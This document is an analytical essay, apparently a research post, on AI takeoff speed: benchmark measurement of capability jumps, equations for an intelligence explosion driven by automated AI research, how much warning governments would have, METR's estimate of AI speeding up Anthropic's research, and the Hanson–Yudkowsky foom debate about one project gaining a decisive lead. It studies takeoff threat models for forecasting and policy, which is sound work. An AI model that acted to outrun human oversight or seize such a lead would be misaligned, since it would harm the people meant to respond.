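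Sinha and colleagues also derived a formula for how small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model can do. If reliability per step is a constant p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). They found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. With s at 50%, the formula gives error rates of 0.03% and 0.16% per step, a difference that few ordinary tests would detect. A change in training also produced a very large jump on this narrow task. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100.

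A pass mark can also hide progress until a model is good enough to pass. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees on any task, but when graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If a slightly better model meets the standard on several tasks at once, the pass rate will jump from zero even though the grades rose only modestly.

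### Single benchmarks

If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, its total score changes much as the score on a single task would. A wide range of difficulty makes the total change more smoothly. The table shows the chance of completing tasks of four lengths, and the average score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Average score |
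|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 57% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 82% |

Each tenfold cut in errors raises the success rate on one group of tasks from almost zero to 37%, but the average success rate across all the groups rises by about 24 percentage points each time.

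FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a fairly narrow measure. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures are for different versions of the test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's corrections to the questions raised scores generally, so some of the gain came from those corrections.

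Most of the gain could have come without a jump in mathematical ability. Converting a score x into log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), stretches out the two ends of the percentage scale. If the log-odds had risen steadily over those 14 months, the score would have gained about 2 points a month at the start, 12 in the middle and 1 at the end. It would have reached 81% in late April 2026 and 90% in early June. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5, released in April, and 88% for Claude Fable 5, released in June. These two intermediate scores fit fast and fairly steady progress, though they can't rule out a jump, especially in the earlier months.

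The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The step from 21% to 41.3% is half of the whole gain from 2.5% in percentage points, but 29% of it in log-odds. Fable 5.2 made a large advance by either measure, but the percentages exaggerate the last step's share of the progress.

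### Combined indexes

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmark results to place models on a single scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts more than 40 benchmarks in it. In the index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. A single statistical fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties, along with how steeply scores rise with capability on each benchmark. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale.

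This construction smooths progress in three ways. It straightens each benchmark's S-curve, so the rapid middle stretch no longer looks like a surge. A benchmark on which every model scores near 0% or 100% has little effect on how the models compare. And an unusual gain on one benchmark has little effect when it is combined with results from dozens of others. For example, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor, which runs the test, had never recorded a larger jump between consecutive leading models. But on Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line and less than one point above the previous best model.

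A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress. Narrower skills can be further from the trend. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31* summarizes an Epoch AI analysis that found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seven months ahead of past trends at turning software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search had probably surged too.

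The newest models are somewhat ahead of the index's overall trend. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. For a record-setting model released on 9 November 2026, the line gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon afterwards. The six-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the line is equal to about five months of progress. Because two models from different companies scored at the top of the range, there is some evidence that progress has sped up again.

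The evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores on the index change as Epoch AI adds results. Lee's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 166, but it was 169 in the November newsletter. If the scores of all the leading models have shifted by three points, about half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend disappears.

METR's time horizon combines tasks differently. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this length was doubling every seven months. The fitted curve smooths out luck on individual tasks, and steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But when a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on extrapolation, so a sudden rise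 may reflect the shortage of long tasks more than an improvement in the model.

The time horizon also depends on how reliable a system has to be. In the simple model with constant reliability per step, the tasks a system completes 99% of the time are a 69th as long as those it completes half the time. Both lengths double at the same rate, but the first is about six doublings behind. At seven months per doubling, someone who needs 99% reliability has to wait about three and a half years longer for a task of any given length than someone who accepts 50%.

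### Gaps between releases

Even a perfect measure will show steps if people can apply it only when a new model comes out. If capability doubles every month inside a company that releases a model every six months, the public sees it rise 64-fold at each release. These steps aren't discontinuities by the AI Impacts method, because they come on schedule. But people can't tell from the public record alone whether capability doubled every month or rose 64-fold in a single breakthrough the week before release.

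More frequent releases, or several developers taking turns, make the steps smaller. If six equally advanced companies each released a model every six months, one company per month, the best public model would double in capability each month. Something similar has happened on Epoch AI's index, where the 13 record-setting models came out an average of 53 days apart and raised the record by an average of about two points. With one release a year, the same progress would have come in steps of 14 points.

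AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, may have made steady progress that DeepMind's staff could follow but that looked like a sudden jump to people who saw only public results. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that its development could have been incremental within the company. The reader added that its main techniques had been public for years and that the achievement lay in combining them.

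### Choosing a measure in hindsight

Yudkowsky objects that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but when it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Somebody later finds the right measure and shows that the rate of progress never changed.

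The objection is right about measures chosen after the results are known. If someone can choose among 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking smooth by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The steady line for FrontierMath Tier 4 has this weakness because its scale and end points were chosen that way. People looking for jumps can also choose their measures afterwards. If a new model has a 5% chance of an unusually large gain on each of 40 unrelated benchmarks, there is an 87% chance of at least one such gain.

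A measure chosen in advance allows a real test, because later results can contradict the forecast. Epoch AI fitted its line to data from 1 September 2026 and gave a range for later dates, so the November models could have landed far outside that range. They landed at its upper edge, so someone who expected AI to leap years ahead of the trend that autumn would have been wrong.

But a successful forecast of an index doesn't answer Yudkowsky's concern that the index may be a poor guide to what AI can do to the world. To answer it, a forecaster also has to say in advance how the index relates to some practical result. For example, between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, the index rose by five points and the share of acceptable freelance projects rose from about 21% to 41.3%. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate per point, the share will reach 90% when the index is at about 187. Two models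 are a very weak basis for a forecast, but results from later models can prove it wrong.

A fair test of whether AI progress jumps would settle several things before the results come in:

- The forecasters name the measure, the scale on which they will plot it, and the practical result it is supposed to predict. They report every measure they try.
- They state the period and type of curve they will use for the trend, the normal range around it, and how far outside that range a result has to be to count as a jump.
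- They compare models on the same version of the test, with the same tools and the same spending per task.
- The test has enough questions to detect weak abilities, and enough variety in difficulty that the leading models don't score near 0% or 100%. Where possible, it gives partial credit as well as a pass-or-fail score.
- Developers supply dated results from before release, at intervals much shorter than the jump in question.

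*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks for a supposed jump in a single ability, such as varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible improvement. These checks would help distinguish a new ability from a better grasp of the test's format.

The size that counts as a jump should depend on how much warning people need. Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 170, with a range of 166 to 176, for a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027. A model a full year ahead of the trend would score about 184, and a government that needs a year to respond would already have lost all its warning time. To meet AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, the model would have to score about 312, which is 1.7 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above the weakest model in Epoch AI's data.

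## How small innovations can produce a fast takeoff

Computer-generated faces improved quickly without any single large advance. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, then a new kind of neural network, could produce only low-quality black-and-white faces. By late 2018, these networks were producing faces that looked almost like photographs. Matthew Barnett used this as an example of progress that was fast but continuous. In Barnett's account, no project leapt far ahead, because each paper made minor improvements to earlier work and used more computing power.

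Progress can be this fast without feedback. A better face generator doesn't help anybody design the next one, so the field moved fast only because small improvements came often and computing budgets grew. Barnett didn't measure image quality or list the steps, so the example only illustrates fast granular progress. Barnett thought generated video would probably follow the same path, from short low-resolution clips to high definition, so high-definition video in late 2019 would have been a surprise that broke the pattern.

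Frequent small improvements, such as two 1% gains a day, make capability grow at a constant percentage rate. If better AI also makes improvements come more often, the growth rate rises, and takeoff can be much faster even if every improvement is small.

### The feedback loop as an equation

If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that last up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second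 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

They model the loop with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a system can do with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes the returns to labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows by the same percentage each year if β is 0, but only by the same amount each year if β is 1.

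With full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

The constant c sets the initial pace. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so growth accelerates if ε is positive, stays exponential if ε is zero, and slows if ε is negative. The returns parameter r is λ/β, so ε is positive exactly when r is above 1.

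Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long. Software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, the first five doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. The first nine take about 17 months in total, instead of about 40 at a constant pace. By then A has grown 512-fold and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

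The infinite series of doublings would take 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Infinite progress is impossible, so Chan and colleagues treat this date as a sign that the equation stops working before then. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The equation is more useful for the period before that, when progress could speed up several times over.

This acceleration doesn't require a large innovation at any point. If we divide the growth into 1% improvements, one arrives about every two days at the start, and about five arrive each day once progress is ten times as fast. Each is worth only two days of progress at the initial rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

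### Disagreement over r

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow even after full automation. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

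Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be lower or higher than estimated. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, and some improvements, such as the Transformer, help much more when computing power is plentiful. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on extra computing power, and r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools. The equation also treats a more capable AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, gains in capability matter more than the equation implies.

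λ is also surprisingly high at 1.40, since economists usually assume it is at most 1. With this value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to acceleration. If we set λ to 1 and keep r the same, β becomes 0.72 and ε becomes 0.28. Each doubling then takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and the series adds up to 26 months instead of 19. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the timing also depends on λ and β separately.

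*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the quantity A combines. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow down the rest. Improving only capability spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

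Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, and efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ about tenfold, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. These returns aren't directly comparable with the r of 1.39, because Tadepalli doesn't assume that AI can do all research tasks. But both analyses find a substantial chance that the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion.

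### Improvements that arrive at random

Chan and colleagues' equation describes smooth growth with no separate innovations, so it can't show whether their size matters. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the smooth growth with improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies capability, A, by 1 + h, so h is 0.01 for a 1% improvement, 1 for a doubling and 9 for a tenfold gain. The average wait for the next improvement is inversely proportional to A^ε, so when ε is positive, improvements come faster as capability grows.

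After each improvement, the average wait is multiplied by (1 + h)^−ε. If ε is positive, this factor is below 1 and the waits add up to a finite time, just as the doublings did. If ε is zero or negative, the waits don't get shorter and the total is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that the same is true when the sizes of the improvements vary at random. So in this model, growth explodes if and only if r is above 1, whatever the sizes of the improvements.

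The size of the innovations does affect when the explosion happens, which is the moment A becomes infinite in the model. The table uses an ε of 0.39, and every case starts at an average pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement | Average months to explosion | 5–95% range in months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
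| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The average for 1% improvements is 16.7 months rather than 19 because small improvements speed up progress before the first doubling is complete, so that doubling takes about 4 months instead of 4.5. If it took 4.5 months in the smooth equation, the explosion would again come after 19 months.

The ranges differ because random variation averages out more over many short waits than over a few long ones. The date is about as predictable as the total of 515 random waits of equal average length with 1% improvements, seven with doublings, and two or three with tenfold improvements. The early waits matter most because they are the longest. The wait for the first doubling averages 4.5 of the 19 months, and the wait for the first tenfold improvement averages 15 of the 25.

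The date is harder to predict when improvements differ in size. Li and colleagues show that, for a given average date and initial rate of arrival, equal improvements give the narrowest spread of possible dates. In their example with unequal sizes, most improvements are smaller than average and a few are much larger, and the spread is up to 1.4 times as wide.

If improvements are small, uncertainty about r matters far more than luck in their timing. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. When r is above 1, the smooth equation takes a median of 17 months to explode, but it takes more than five years in 15% of cases and more than ten years in 7%. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1. For example, the explosion takes almost 11 years when r is 1.05 and β is 1.01.

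### How much warning each size gives

Smaller improvements also give more warning. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether progress is steadily exponential or each improvement is speeding up the next. The observer knows the initial rate of arrival and how strong any acceleration would be. The table shows how many improvements the observer must see to keep the chance of either kind of mistake at 5% or less, and how much time is then left if progress is accelerating.

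| Each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months elapsed | Pace compared with the start | Average months left | 5–95% range of months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3.0 times | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

The observer can detect the acceleration before A has grown fourfold if each improvement adds 1%, but not until A has grown 512-fold if each improvement doubles it. When improvements are small, the evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements, because each new wait adds information and differs more than the last from what steady progress would predict. If each improvement speeds up the next by an eighth as much, the observer needs about four times as many improvements, which together speed up progress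 half as much on a logarithmic scale.

As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks in months, but not as a fraction of the time left. That uncertainty affects when a government would have to act. Suppose a government needs 12 months to respond and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. With doublings, it would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The table starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance. With 1% improvements, the government could wait until the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months.

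Real observers would do worse than this one, because they see published models, research papers and test scores rather than every useful improvement, and they don't know the initial rate at which improvements arrive. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who doesn't know this rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect an acceleration. For 1% improvements, that would cut the remaining time from ten months to about seven and a half. If the observer also doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, since a very weak acceleration looks almost the same as none.

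The dates also depend on how one makes the cases comparable. Li and colleagues start each case with the same average growth in the logarithm of A. If the cases instead started with the same average growth in A itself, tenfold gains would have to be rarer, because they raise A much more than they raise its logarithm. The average time to explosion would rise from 19 to 27 months with doublings, and from 25 to 99 months with tenfold improvements. The chance of an explosion within a year would fall below 5% in both cases, so large improvements don't necessarily make an early explosion more likely. The relative spread and the number of improvements needed for detection would stay the same.

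Nobody has measured h for AI research as a whole. The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea for routine improvements, since its records are about as random as 20 equal steps of 19% each. In Li and colleagues' model, steps of that size lead to an explosion in 17 months on average, with a standard deviation of about three months. That spread is much closer to the result for 10% improvements than to the result for doublings. But even a few new designs like the Transformer would widen the range.

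### When each round takes time

The calculations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, developers often have to train a new model first, and Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay removes the finite-time explosion, however high r is. During a three-month delay, the AI workforce depends only on software that already exists, so progress in those months has a limit.

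Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, A would grow from 100 times its initial value to 10,000 times in about 6.4 months, and to 100 million times in another 6.4 months. A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but takeoff from one specified level of capability to another could still take only months.

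In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Some equations without a delay also produce growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, dA/dt = A log A produces an exponential of an exponential. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β. Both are about 1.39 at Chan and colleagues' values, but only because β is close to 1.

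A fixed generation time can also make the capability curve more uneven. If developers introduce improvements only when they train a new model, all the small gains from the previous three months take effect together. At one doubling every 4.5 months, those gains combine to a factor of 1.6, or about 100 if research runs ten times as fast. By the AI Impacts method, the hundredfold step is a little over two years ahead of the old trend, well short of a ten-year jump. It could still cause the problem Ord warns about, in which each new model is so much more capable than the last that people cannot learn from the failures of systems in between.

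### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a larger AI workforce doesn't supply any. The limited evidence that Chan and colleagues review suggests that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the computing power a given experiment needs, but they also make it possible to train larger models, and improving those models requires larger experiments.

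Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do this more reliably. But if the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, small experiments may understate the value of the most important ideas. Millions of AI researchers could then find many modest improvements quickly but still have to wait for scarce chips to identify the large ones.

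The choice of experiments matters as well as their number. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Better choices would ease a shortage of computing power, because developers would use less of it on unproductive experiments.

Tasks that only humans can do are another possible bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, research output can rise only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is more than 350-fold, because people can concentrate on the few that remain. The last stages of automation therefore matter far more than the early ones. These limits depend on how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little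 work on another. Tadepalli's 49% does not account for shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it may be too high.

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the current pace of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and check whether they worked, but biology depends more on slow and expensive physical experiments. The feedback loop could therefore speed up AI research long before it speeds up progress in biology.

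*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other economically valuable work. A takeoff could then look very fast on tests of AI research and slower in the rest of the economy.

### Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research

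AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day. But these figures don't measure how much faster research has become, because a company can delegate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

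METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on research speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year. A chart in 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, shows them gaining about 29 points a year from October 2025. The slope changed without a jump in the scores. After a year at the new rate, the score was about 14 points above the old trend, which equals 11 months of progress at the earlier pace.

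The size of the change is uncertain. METR's main estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap may exist because the method understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

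METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

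If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Replacing 1.9 with 1.4 gives about 1.3. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted the 1.7 figure for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a rapid takeoff. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

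This was a large change of mind. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by then had been less than 4%. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check METR's estimate carefully, especially since it was the largest single influence on the new forecast.

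Some of their methods reach similar dates without assuming further feedback. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research judgement has AI replacing human researchers in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. As with the generated faces, fast progress could bring a fast takeoff even if the pace stopped rising. But these forecasts depend on the trends behind them being reliable, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps.

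A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point had actually raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, research productivity would grow 3.3-fold each year at 9% per point and sevenfold at 15%. They emphasized that both the threshold and the estimate were very uncertain and that the effect had recently been growing. METR's report came out seven weeks later, and Lifland and colleagues infer from it that each point now raises productivity by more than before.

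If AI's contribution stopped growing at its present level, Anthropic's models would keep improving at about twice the old rate. If AI took over all the research and r were 1.39, software progress would become another three and a half times faster within a year, unless one of the bottlenecks prevented this. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year, so another assessment in late 2027 should make it much easier to tell these possibilities apart. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the human researchers by then.

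## Where takeoff arguments slide from one claim to another

Many arguments about takeoff start from good evidence for one claim and reach a conclusion about another through an unstated premise. Some of these premises are plausible, so identifying one doesn't refute the argument, but it does show what needs to be checked.

Several of the arguments also involve a fourth matter, one developer's lead over the others. We can measure a lead in capability, as the gap between the leader's performance and the runner-up's, or in time, as how long the runner-up will take to reach the leader's present level. A lead depends on who makes the innovations and how soon others get them. The size of innovations, the shape of the curve and the speed of progress don't determine either.

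### Small innovations and small leads

Robin Hanson argues that no AI project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements and AI research is no exception. To get from the size of innovations to the size of a project's lead, we have to add that small advantages don't accumulate in one project, because rivals copy them, buy them or find them independently.

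Suppose two companies start with equal performance, then one finds three 1% improvements a day and the other finds two. If both keep everything secret, after a year the leader's performance is 38 times its rival's, although no single improvement exceeded 1%. The rival would need another six months to find the 365 improvements it lacks. If both companies publish everything, neither has a lead. Large innovations don't guarantee a lead either. The Transformer was one of the largest in recent AI, but Google published it, and its rivals built their own language models on it.

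Hanson has offered some support for the missing premise. He wrote that a firm can gain a great deal from one secret improvement to one product, but a nation combines the work of many firms and would hurt itself by refusing to share ideas with other nations. Nations therefore grow more steadily than firms. He compared a Go program to a single firm's product and general AI to a nation, because general AI would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy. Because this argument is about breadth and sharing, it would keep some of its force even if innovations were large. But a few companies now develop very broad AI systems and keep many of their methods secret, so broad ability doesn't require nationwide sharing. Hanson's conclusion has held up better than his comparison, since the leading companies have stayed close to one another on public tests.

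Hanson expects AI progress to be granular but not slow. He thinks change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers, and that it will spread across the world. He asks how fast one system could improve relative to everyone else at the time. If every project became a thousand times as capable in a week, progress would be very fast, but nobody would gain a lead. Yudkowsky nevertheless told the podcaster Sam Harris that on Hanson's thesis these things "necessarily go very slow", because AI has to repeat the work of human civilization.

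Some of the confusion may come from a separate forecast about when takeoff would begin. In 2017 Hanson also wrote that, at past rates of progress, AI with human-level ability across the whole economy might take centuries. This was about the wait before takeoff rather than the length of takeoff itself, and progress since then has made the forecast wait look much too long.

### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

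In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating what Yudkowsky calls "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of it as a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one system far smarter than anything else around. This definition includes both the speed of the increase and the system's lead over everything else, so evidence for foom has to support both.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program became superhuman after three days of playing against itself, using four of Google's specialized AI chips. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, whereas the previous version had used a separate network for each task.

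Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters more than an AI system's basic design, since the program did without centuries of human knowledge of Go. He also noted that one laboratory built it without the market full of specialized components that Hanson expected AI companies to depend on. And computer Go had gone from posing no real threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any self-improvement.

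These observations support different claims. The simple design is evidence about how many parts a strong system needs, not about the size of innovations, because researchers can reach a simple design through many small steps. The single laboratory is evidence about leads, and the two years are evidence about speed. Each lesson also depends on Go resembling the broad range of tasks in the wider debate. Yudkowsky recognized that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, but thought Hanson's view should have ruled out such rapid progress even there.

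The speed doesn't show that there was a jump either. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, looked at the original AlphaGo's first win over a professional and found that experts had disagreed about how far off such a win was. Rémi Coulom, who designed a leading Go program, had expected it to take about another decade. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which missed by only one year. The trend then slowed, so an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but said that a fair forecast should also have allowed for Google's much greater effort and hardware. A lead of a few years would be well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

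Hanson replied with the earthquake comparison, arguing that one large case should barely change the estimated distribution. How much it should change depends on why we noticed the advance. Suppose we don't know whether 1% or 5% of AI advances are large. Picking one at random and finding that it is large favours the 5% view by five to one. But people noticed AlphaGo Zero because it was impressive. Finding at least one large advance among 100 favours the 5% view by only 1.6 to one, because we would probably have found one either way. Finding at least two favours it by 3.6 to one, which supports Hanson's remark that a second large advance would be stronger evidence.

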